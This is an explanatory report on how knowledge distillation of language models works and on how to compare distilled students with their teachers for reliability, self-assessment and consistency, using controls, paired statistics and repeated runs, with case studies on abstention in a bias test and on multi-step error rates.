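# How reliable distilled AI models are, and how well they judge their own answers, compared with frontier models

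## What distillation is and which models are distilled

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model on the outputs of another. The teacher model supplies the outputs, and the student, or distilled model, learns from them. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. With language models, the procedure can be very simple. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described it as prompting one model and using its outputs to train another.

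Developers distil their own models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists making smaller, more efficient versions of a flagship model as one legitimate use of distillation. Others distil models without the developer's permission. Toner cites a report in which Anthropic attributed over 16 million interactions, from more than 24,000 accounts, to distillation attempts by the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

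Replacing a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) with a student distilled from it saves money, but users need to know how much the student learned from its teacher. Benchmark scores measure part of this. The rest depends on what the training signal contained, which differs among the three common distillation methods.

### Next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

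$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it.

In a simplified example, only three tokens have a real chance of following the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.70 to Canberra, 0.20 to Sydney and 0.10 to Melbourne. Before training, the student assigns 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in the same order. Someone reading the teacher's answer would usually see only "Canberra". The probabilities for Sydney and Melbourne, which reflect the teacher's uncertainty, stay inside the model unless someone extracts them.

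### Response distillation

In response distillation the teacher writes an answer, $y^*$, and training makes that text more probable for the student. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L_{\text{response}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability. (The teacher's will be $p_T$, and all logarithms are natural.) If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss at this position is $-\ln 0.50 = 0.69$, and it reaches zero only when the student gives Canberra a probability of 1. Nothing in the text records that Sydney had one chance in five. And in one draw out of five the teacher writes "Sydney", in which case training pushes the student towards the wrong city.

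Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trace this loss of information to the standard practice of sampling one answer from the teacher and treating it as the target. The ideal objective would weight every possible answer by the teacher's probability of giving it, but that sum is too large to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A student trained on a thousand sampled answers to the same prompt would see "Canberra" about 700 times and learn to give it a probability near 0.70. A student trained on one sample can't learn that frequency from the prompt alone, though similar questions elsewhere in the training data may restore some of the lost information.

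In Cui and Pei's experiments, a distilled student's answers vary too little from one run to the next, while students trained separately from the same teacher still differ a good deal from each other. They also studied a much simpler task, predicting house prices in Boston, where they could add noise to the teacher's outputs and distil 1,000 students at each noise level. Disagreement among linear models grew roughly in proportion to the noise, and disagreement among neural networks grew faster. Predicting house prices is very different from generating text, but two students with the same teacher and the same recipe are still not interchangeable, so a good test result for one is weaker evidence about the other than it might seem.

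Response distillation passes on the answers, format, tone, and hedges in the teacher's written output, along with its reasoning where the training text includes it.

### Logit distillation

Logit distillation uses the teacher's probabilities themselves. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes them.) At every position, training reduces the divergence between the two next-token distributions:

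$$L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p_S(v \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. For the Australian example it comes to

$$0.70 \ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.50} + 0.20 \ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.40} + 0.10 \ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.10} = 0.236 - 0.139 + 0 = 0.097$$

and it falls to zero only when all three of the student's numbers equal the teacher's. A single training example now carries both facts: Canberra is the favourite, and Sydney is a live alternative. If the teacher's probabilities are themselves badly off, the student learns that too.

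The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its plain form, a vocabulary that both models share. It also requires storage, because a full distribution includes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Google reduced this storage for its Gemini 2.5 models by keeping only the most probable tokens at each position, according to *Gemini 2.5*, a set of online notes that reproduces passages from the company's technical report. The student then learns the teacher's most probable alternatives but not the many unlikely ones.

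### On-policy distillation

Both methods so far usually train the student on text that somebody else wrote. In use, though, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and a teacher's polished answers contain few examples of how to recover from a bad start. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token of it:

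$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \left[ \log p_S(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over answers that the student produces. If the student writes "Sydney", the score is $\ln 0.20 - \ln 0.40 = -0.69$, a penalty. "Canberra" scores $+0.34$ and "Melbourne" scores zero. The loss is the negative of the average score, weighted by how often the student writes each word, which is 0.109. This differs from the 0.097 above because the weights are now the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

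Because of this change of weights, the student is penalized heavily for tokens that it writes often and to which the teacher assigns low probability. Tokens the student never writes are not scored, so a student that has dropped a reasonable alternative may never recover it. On-policy distillation is therefore good at passing on the teacher's scoring of the student's actual errors, but less reliable at passing on the full range of the teacher's possible outputs. Some versions also give the teacher information that the student does not have, such as a worked solution.

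### What an outside customer can use

Someone who can use the teacher only through a commercial interface generally receives text. Some interfaces also return probabilities for a few leading tokens, but many return none, which rules out the logit method and the standard on-policy method. Providers of reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) often hide those steps or replace them with a summary. This leaves the student less to learn from in response distillation, because it gets the teacher's conclusion without the alternatives the teacher tried and rejected.

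Providers can lift the restriction for their own customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, in early access, trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on both the final answers and the "raw thoughts" (internal reasoning) of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A method from Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research also partly gets around the missing probabilities. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes how the company, which sells computing infrastructure for AI, used it to distil the small open model Qwen3-4B from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The student writes its own answers, and another model, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the teacher's. The discriminator's judgement serves as the reward, so training doesn't use the teacher's probabilities. The student practises on its own text, but the score reflects how much an answer resembles the teacher's writing.

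### Which models have a documented teacher

From here on, *distilled* describes only a model whose developer, or whoever trained it, has stated that a stronger model's outputs were used to train it. A cheap model without such a statement is a *small model*, even if its size and price suggest it was distilled.

DeepSeek's R1-Distill models are the clearest example. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, its reasoning model, describes them as existing Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples produced with R1, which is response distillation with the reasoning included. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes two stages of distillation for the smaller models in the family. The first is response distillation from larger Qwen3 models. The second is on-policy, meaning that the small model writes responses and is trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.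 Google's reports on its open Gemma models describe logit distillation for the two smaller sizes of Gemma 2 and for all of Gemma 3.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by one of the people who built the research institute Ai2's open Olmo models, describes those models as distilled from a mix of open and closed models and calls distillation an industry standard. It also describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as distilled in large part from Chinese open-weight models. The description is not Nvidia's own, but the company has published the datasets for the later stages of Nemotron's training, so outsiders can check it.

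Some of Google's Flash models, the cheaper line of the Gemini family, are documented as distilled, while the documentation for others is unclear. According to the notes on Gemini 2.5, the models of Flash size and below in that series are distilled, as are those in the earlier 1.5 series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes the next generation's model only as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) likewise describes its model as based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and refers readers to the older model's card for the training data. "Based on" could mean distillation, a shared architecture, or further training of the same network. This report therefore counts Gemini 3 Flash and 3.8 Flash as small models rather than distilled ones, which splits the product line but avoids guessing how they were trained.

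Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page presents it as a model for high-volume work such as classification and routing, at a fortieth of the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for shorter prompts. In its public training summary, Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among Haiku 5.5's sources. The entry for Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, has nearly the same phrase, so the phrase doesn't establish that Haiku 5.5 was distilled.

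GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, is in the same position. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Luna's training in one sentence, which states that Luna and the larger Sol use the same types of data and training as the flagship, Astra. Astra itself learned partly from other models' text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as generators of synthetic training data.

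This is why the rule requires a *stronger* model as the teacher. Under Toner's broad definition, Astra would count as distilled even though its named teachers are its own weaker predecessors. Almost every model on the market might then qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish the models whose reliability is in question.

The drawback of this rule is that the models with documented teachers are mostly open-weight models or older commercial ones, while developers publish only a sentence or two about the training of the cheap models a business is most likely to buy in late 2026. Experiments on the first group can show what distillation does, but applying their results to Haiku 5.5 or Luna is an inference, so a buyer of either has to test that model directly.

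### Three things to compare

The phrase "as good as the teacher" covers three separate properties, and a distilled model can match its teacher in one but not the others. Reliability is how often a model's answers are right, and whether they stay right when someone asks again. Self-assessment is how well the model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. Behaviour in argument is what the model does when a user objects, whether or not the objection is sound.

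A student can be as reliable as its teacher on the kinds of question its training covered but judge its own answers less well, because the teacher's text gave the answers without their probabilities. It can also reproduce the teacher's self-assessment, including phrases such as "90% sure", but be less reliable, because the phrase is easier to learn than the knowledge that justified it. And it can match the teacher on both but still respond differently to objections, because a training set of single questions and answers doesn't show when the teacher changed its answer after an objection and when it didn't.

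## Designing a fair comparison between student and teacher

Suppose a teacher answers 440 of 500 test questions correctly (88%) and its student answers 420 (84%). The 4-point gap could come from distillation or from other differences between the two models. The student is usually smaller and often started from a different base model (the model as it stood before fine-tuning), and the teacher went through fine-tuning of its own. If the student scored 76% before distillation, the training raised its score by 8 points.

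Someone who only wants to know whether the student can do a particular job may not care what causes any difference between it and the teacher, so a direct comparison on questions from that job is enough. Predicting how the next distilled model will turn out requires knowing what distillation itself did, and that requires testing more models.

### Which models to include

The table extends the example with invented scores for three more models.

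| Model | Score | How it differs from the distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88% | Size, base model and all training |
| Distilled student | 84% | |
| Untouched student | 76% | It lacks the extra training |
| Fine-tuning control | 82% | Its training answers came from another source |
| Same-size model trained without the teacher | 81% | Ideally, only the missing teacher |

The fine-tuning control is the same student trained on the same prompts, but with answers that don't come from the teacher. Here it gains 6 points over the untouched student. Fine-tuning without the teacher's answers would therefore account for 6 of the 8 points the distilled student gained, and the teacher's answers for the other 2. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies the same idea to logit distillation by comparing pairs of students with the same architecture and settings, one trained on the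 teacher's probabilities and the other on the true labels.

The untouched student has to be the exact model that training started from. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, list Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting point of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-7B. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) instead compares the distilled model with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a related model that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. This choice sensibly keeps the ability to follow instructions from being mistaken for the ability to reason. But the Instruct model had training that the distilled model never received, so the difference between them isn't due only to R1's answers.

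A same-size model trained without the teacher shows whether distillation was worth doing at all. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, built this comparison into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Their students learned from a mixture of ordinary text and a teacher's next-token probabilities:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{logit}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the teacher and keeps everything else the same, including the order of the data and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Without a teacher, a student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 40.1% over 15 benchmarks. The strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 46.6% and improved the student's average by a relative 2.8%, or roughly one percentage point. Comparing the distilled student only with its teacher would show that it was more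 than five points behind, but not that the teacher had helped.

Lu and Liu also tried a teacher with the same size and training budget as the student, differing only in its random seed. It still improved the student's average by 1.5%. They picked the best of six values of $\alpha$ for each type of test, which slightly inflates the distilled students' scores, but the result suggests that not every gain from distillation is knowledge transferred from a better model.

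As a control, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, replaced the teacher with one that gives every possible answer the same probability. Across more than 4,000 models, the largest improvements in accuracy often came from this replacement, probably because it discourages the student from fitting its training data too closely. Most of the models handled images or sound, and the language models were tiny, so the finding may not carry over to a modern chatbot. The control is still easy to add wherever the student trains on probabilities.

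They also checked whether students agreed with their teachers more than the controls did, separating questions the teacher got right from those it got wrong. Where distillation clearly made a student resemble its teacher, agreement often rose more on the teacher's mistakes. Part of that could be a ceiling effect, since competent models already agree on most questions the teacher gets right. Even so, copied errors are a problem for anyone who plans to use the teacher to check the student.

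None of these comparisons shows how the results would change with a different teacher. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on identical prompts with different teachers scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on CL-bench, a benchmark of learning from context. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 and produced the weakest student.

### Comparing answers question by question

The 4-point gap in the example could also be luck. If the teacher and student had each answered their own random set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) would be

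$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{500} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{500}} = 0.0219$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points. The gap could plausibly be anything from −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the test hasn't established that the teacher is better.

But both models answered the same questions, and that calculation throws the information away. Suppose the answers line up like this:

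| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | 410 | 30 |
| **Teacher wrong** | 10 | 50 |

Score each question +1 if only the teacher is right, −1 if only the student is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.04, but most of the scores are zero, and the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{500}\left(\frac{30+10}{500} - 0.04^2\right)} = 0.0125$$

The margin is now about 2.5 points and the plausible range runs from 1.5 to 6.5. The gap is established, with no extra questions.

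Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, there would be about 70 questions that only the teacher got right and 50 that only the student got right, and the paired margin would be back at 4.3 points. A student trained on its teacher's answers probably shares more of the teacher's errors than an unrelated model would, so pairing is especially useful here.

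Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same test. Under his assumptions, a test needs 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, so he suggests at least 1,000 for a new test.

The 1,000 questions have to be independent. Answers to five questions about one document, or to one question in ten languages, tend to be right or wrong together. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A company that writes 500 test questions from 50 of its contracts has much less evidence than 500 independent questions would provide.

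### Noise between runs

A student model chooses its words partly at random, so it might get 420 questions right today and 412 tomorrow. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions drawn. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

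After Wang paired the answers, prediction noise was larger than data noise for most of the pairs of models he compared. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test can distinguish them. Pairing lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

To measure the noise in distilled models' scores, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models, all derived from R1's outputs, 20 times each on three mathematics tests. On the small tests, changing only the random seed moved accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. One of these tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer adds more than 3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size. R1-Distill-7B's accuracy on AIME'24 also varied by up to 6% across five computing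 clusters.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is, to reduce variation between runs. Doing so turns a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly into certain success, and a 40% chance into certain failure. The runs then agree, but the test no longer measures the model as people will use it, and scores vary more from question to question.

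Repeated runs of one student also can't show how a second student trained the same way would perform. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes evaluation seeds, which change the answers a fixed model gives, from training seeds, which produce different models. Differences between students of one teacher, which Cui and Pei also observed, can be larger than the effects researchers want to measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models on Greek reasoning written mostly by two commercial frontier models. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

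That 7.7-point spread was about twice the sampling error for their 1,000 questions, and larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They estimated that confirming even the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per version. Few teams will pay for that many, which is a reason to treat most published differences of two or three points between training recipes as unproven.

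A simple check on all of this is to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, a problem that a null test is a good way to catch.

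### A case study: the "unknown" option

Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, applied most of these controls to one behaviour, declining to answer. He used BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias in which every question offers two people and an "unknown" option. In half the questions, the text doesn't give enough information to choose either person, so "unknown" is correct. For example, a question might mention a grandfather and a grandson in a shop and ask which of them is bad with computers. In the other half, the text gives the answer, and "unknown" is wrong. Each half has 12,148 items, and every model answered with five sampling seeds.

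The study covers four students: Gemma-2-2B, Phi-3.5-mini, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B. Each learned from a larger model's answers to 51,760 general prompts. The fine-tuning controls used the same prompts with answers from Alpaca-cleaned, a public dataset. Rath calls those answers human-written, but Stanford's original Alpaca project generated its answers with an OpenAI model. The control therefore isolates the effect of this particular teacher's answers, not of machine-written answers in general.

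#### Errors in reading the answers

The models answered in free text of up to five tokens, so a program had to extract the letter. A common fallback rule takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the output, so a reply that starts "According to" could count as an answer of A. This matters most for fine-tuned models, because training often changes how a model formats its answers. In the worst cases, the rule would have contaminated up to 91% of the parsed answers, nearly always by recording them as A.

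Rath replaced it with stricter rules, which accept a clear letter, a phrase such as "the answer is B", or text that matches only one option. He excluded any model if the program could read fewer than half of its answers. That removed nine models produced by logit distillation between mismatched vocabularies, none of which gave a readable answer. When the program could read more answers from the student than from the control, or the reverse, he repeated the comparison using only the questions that both had answered readably.

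Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a similar problem in their low-scoring run, where 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. A drop in accuracy can be partly due to formatting errors, and both matter to a customer whose software relies on that final line.

#### A gain that came from not answering

One distilled version of SmolLM2-1.7B, trained on answers from Gemma-2-9B, seemed much less biased than the undistilled student. On questions where the text contradicted the stereotype, it picked the stereotyped answer 23.8% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the undistilled student.

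But the student now named a person on only 59.6% of those questions, compared with about 99% for the untouched model. Among the answers that named someone, 39.9% (23.8/59.6) matched the stereotype, down from 44.5% before. The improvement therefore shrinks to 4.6 points, and accuracy on the same questions fell from 54.9% to 35.9%. Most of the apparent gain came from choosing "unknown" where the text gave the answer.

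Rath then tried to teach SmolLM2-1.7B to decline to answer by mixing examples of correct "unknown" answers into its training data. Versions trained with 1%, 2%, 5% and 7% of such examples learned to overuse that answer. He tested them on 2,376 school science questions that all had answers. With the usual four options, they got 68% to 77% right, close to the untouched student's 76%. When he added a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", they chose it on 63% to 95% of the questions, compared with 14% for the untouched student.

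Adding the extra option cut the accuracy of the version with the most examples from 75% to 4%, because the model had learned to pick that kind of option whenever it appeared. It would have looked like a success on the bias test alone, so a test of whether a model declines when it should also needs questions where declining is wrong.

#### Distillation against the control

The main comparison counts how many of the untouched student's "unknown" answers to the unsettled questions became stereotypes after training. Some answers would have changed even without training. Between two runs of the same untouched model, the share that changed ranged from under 1% to 27%, depending on the model. The table gives each trained model's share minus this background rate, in percentage points, with ranges over three training seeds (Phi-3.5-mini has only one seed).

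| Student and teacher | Background rate | Control, excess | Distilled, excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, from Gemma-2-9B | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, from Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, from Mistral-7B | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B, from OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini declined reliably before training, and distillation lost a few points more of their "unknown" answers than ordinary fine-tuning did. For Gemma-2-2B the difference was 1.6 to 2.8 points, in the same direction at all three seeds. SmolLM2-1.7B rarely declined before training. Its distilled version did about as well as a second run of the untouched model, and about 4 points worse than the control. OLMo-2-1B was so inconsistent before training that the comparison can't show much.

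There is reasonable evidence that the effect is real but small, although three seeds agreeing is limited support. When Rath adjusted for how often each Gemma-2-2B model chose stereotypes overall, the ranges for control and distillation overlapped. An earlier single run on SmolLM2-1.7B showed a contrast three times as large, but the repeated runs didn't reproduce it. However, on questions where the text gave the answer, the distilled SmolLM2-1.7B was 2 to 4 points more accurate than its control.

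The largest student in the study has 3.8 billion parameters, and the study uses only one bias benchmark, which is in English and covers American stereotypes. The result also depends on the multiple-choice format. When Rath removed the options and let two distilled versions of SmolLM2-1.7B answer freely, questions on which they had stopped choosing "unknown" were no more likely than others to produce a stereotype. It would be a stretch to assume the effect would be the same size in a student of a 2026 frontier model, but the method does carry over. At this scale, the four-family comparison and most of the follow-up experiments took about 31 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $83.

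### What a comparison should publish

Outsiders can't build every control for a closed commercial model, because they have neither its untouched version nor its training prompts. They can still compare it properly with the model it would replace, as long as they don't attribute the difference to distillation. At a minimum, a published comparison should include:

- the exact versions of the teacher, the student and its base model, and the source of the training answers;
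- scores for the untouched student and the fine-tuning control, or a statement that they are missing;
- the number of questions, the number of independent groups they fall into, and the paired difference with its margin;
- the temperature, the number of answers per question, and the score from each training seed;
- the difference between two runs of the same model on the same measure;
- the rule for reading answers, and the share it couldn't read for each model;
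- how often each model declined to answer, next to its accuracy, both on questions where declining is right and on questions where it is wrong;
- every model's result on every question, which lets readers redo the paired calculation and, if there are several answers per question, separate the two kinds of noise.

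## Testing reliability: errors, invented answers and repeated runs

A student that answers 420 of 500 test questions correctly may get the same 420 right every time, or it may have an 84% chance on each question. It may admit that it doesn't know the other 80 answers, or it may make them up. The 500 questions may also resemble its training data much more closely than next month's work will. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a reliability test needs four measures:

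- accuracy on familiar tasks, meaning the share of right answers on work like the student's training data;
- accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, meaning the same share on work unlike that data;
- the hallucination rate, meaning the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to get right;
- repeated-run success, meaning the share of tasks the model gets right on every one of $k$ runs.

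To separate familiar from unfamiliar tasks, testers need to know what the student was trained on. A team that trained its own student can hold back some prompts from training to test familiar tasks, then write new ones with a different subject, document type or answer format to test unfamiliar ones. Even a small change can affect the results, as it did when Rath added a "Cannot be determined" option to science questions that his models had answered well. For a commercial small model, the best substitute is material that has never been online, such as the tester's own recent documents.

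The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a related check on its benchmark of factual knowledge. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), 86 models scored almost the same on the benchmark's public questions as on its private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The models evidently gained little from any chance to see the public questions. But both sets contain the same kind of question, so the check doesn't test unfamiliar kinds of work.

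### Getting it right every time

Suppose a model has probability $q_i$ of getting task $i$ right on any one run, and each run is a fresh attempt. Its success on all $k$ runs, averaged over $N$ tasks, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^{\,k}$$

If every $q_i$ is 0.84, the model gets only $0.84^5 \approx 42\%$ of the tasks right five times in a row. A model that always solves the same 84% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 84% over any number of runs. Both models have the same average accuracy, but the consistent one is much easier to work with because testing can reveal which tasks it fails.

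This can be estimated from a limited number of runs. If a model got a task right in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 5$, this gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power instead gives 33%, but that shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

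A stable overall score doesn't establish consistency either. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark and scored each model on a single pass through its 6,000 questions, because ten repetitions with a sample of models gave nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation below 0.005. On a scale from −1 to 1, which seems to be the one they meant, a model's score would vary by only about that much even if the model were equally likely to be right or wrong on 900 of the questions ($\sqrt{900}/6000 = 0.005$). The random gains and losses mostly cancel in the total, but a user who asks one of those 900 questions twice could get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the other.

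Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on a distilled model's consistency in *Distillation Traps and Guards*. They distilled Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-8B by several methods and sampled 16 answers to each test question. The table shows the on-policy version's results on difficult problems from BigMath, a mathematics dataset, and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

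| Model | Maths: average | Maths: right at least once | MMLU-Pro: average | MMLU-Pro: right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 62.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 81.5% |
| Untouched student | 52.6% | 69.0% | 29.7% | 68.1% |
| Distilled student | 50.2% | 70.2% | 45.7% | 68.1% |

On maths, the distilled student solved almost as many problems at least once as its teacher did, but its average score was 12 points lower. Dividing each model's average by the share of problems it solved at least once shows that, on those problems, the student was right about 72% of the time, compared with 86% for the teacher. Most of the gap therefore comes from inconsistency, which a user would notice when the student solves a problem on one run and fails it on another.

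On MMLU-Pro, distillation raised the average by 16 points without changing the share of questions solved at least once. This is weak evidence that the student learned only consistency and no new knowledge, because guessing can often produce at least one right answer. The questions have up to ten options, and 16 random guesses among ten options would include the right one 81% of the time. Being right on all 16 runs is a much stricter test, since a guesser has almost no chance of passing it.

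### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $s$, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is $s^n$. Over 20 steps, a model that is right 98% of the time on each step finishes correctly in about 67% of cases ($0.98^{20}$), while one that is right 90% of the time does so in only about 12%. To finish 20 steps correctly nine times out of ten, a model would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each step.

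Establishing rates that high takes a lot of testing. A model has to get 149 independent steps right in a row before we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 98%.

Real steps are rarely independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate success. It underestimates success when failures cluster in certain tasks. If a model gets 100% of steps right in half of the tasks and 96% in the other half, its average is still 98%, but it finishes 72% of the tasks instead of 67%. The formula also underestimates success when the model can repair its mistakes. For example, when a program crashes, the model can see that something went wrong. Catching and fixing half of all mistakes would raise the two results above from 67% to 82% and from 12% to 36%.

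The formula's estimate is too high when later steps are harder than the ones in the test. A model working on step 15 has to keep track of everything it did before, while a test of separate steps usually gives it a short, clean starting point. The formula should use the success rate at each step of a real task after all the earlier steps went right.

The gap between cheap and expensive models is wider on long tasks than single questions might suggest. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports Anthropic's results on multi-stage cyber operations, which the company ran with its safeguards off. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges, the mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. If every challenge had 20 equally difficult steps, the success rates per step would be about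 98%, 96% and 84%. The real challenges surely vary in length and difficulty, so this conversion is only an illustration, but it shows how a model with a tolerable weakness on single steps can be almost unable to complete a long task.

### How distilled students fail

Rechecking an answer can also introduce mistakes. Zhan and colleagues found that some distilled students reached a right answer, rechecked it and then replaced it with a wrong one. This was one of three patterns they identified, but the students came from an unusual experiment, so the patterns may not apply to distilled models in general.

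The researchers wanted to know whether a developer could stop others from distilling its model. They fine-tuned teachers with a reward for correct answers, a penalty for drifting from the original teacher, and a bonus for writing text that a much smaller model would find improbable. For a piece of text $y$, the bonus is

$$\log p_T(y) - \log p_C(y)$$

where $p_C$ is the smaller model's probability. The altered Qwen3-8B averaged 65.1% on the maths problems, slightly more than the original. The student distilled from it averaged 21.5%, less than half of what the untouched student had scored. Zhan and colleagues call such students "misled".

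They then collected questions that a student model got right before distillation, by majority vote over its 16 answers, but got wrong afterwards. They read some of the failures, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find similar ones, and revised their categories as they went.

#### Inventing facts

Many failures on knowledge questions were fluent, confident wrong answers. One plausible but unproven explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher for guessing, and distillation passed on this overconfidence to a student with less knowledge to support it. Zhan and colleagues treat a large gap between "right at least once" and "right by majority vote" as a sign of this failure. On MMLU-Pro as a whole, however, the gap was larger for the untouched Qwen student (about 41 points) than for the misled one (about 30 points). Such a gap shows that a model's answers vary between runs, but it can't by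 itself show that distillation caused the variation.

#### Rechecking a right answer into a wrong one

On reasoning tasks, misled students often reached the correct answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and then changed to an incorrect one. No user had objected, so this is a separate problem from giving in to an argument.

To find the cause, Zhan and colleagues had the teacher continue from the student's partial answer. The teacher kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time, so the partial answer didn't make the error likely for a competent model, and the mistake arose in how the student continued. They conclude that the student had the necessary knowledge but distillation had made it unstable.

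The test is weaker evidence for the first half of that conclusion than it seems. The researchers chose these cases because the student had failed them, so its score was bound to be zero. If it had continued from the same point 16 more times, it might have kept the right answer in many of those attempts. The comparison also leaves out the student as it was before distillation, so the instability may not come from distillation. Repeating the test with all three models would take little compute and would be worthwhile for anyone whose student reasons at length before answering.

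#### Repetition and drifting format

In the third pattern, misled students repeated short phrases and sometimes switched to a different way of labelling their answers. Once the repetition began, they rarely recovered.

This pattern probably explains the worst scores in the study. When the researchers altered a Gemma teacher using only maths problems, the student distilled from it scored 8.8% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 68.9% for the untouched student. Each question on that test has five options, so guessing would score 20%. A score this far below chance suggests that the model often gave no usable answer.

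#### What carries over to ordinary distillation

All three patterns come from students whose teachers were trained to be hard to imitate. In one published example, an altered teacher works out that a farmer earns $18 from selling eggs, then keeps rechecking the sum and considers adding misleading steps before stating the right answer. A student trained on such text would pick up the needless rechecking. The patterns are worth checking for in any student, but their frequency here is weak evidence of how often they occur in students of normal teachers.

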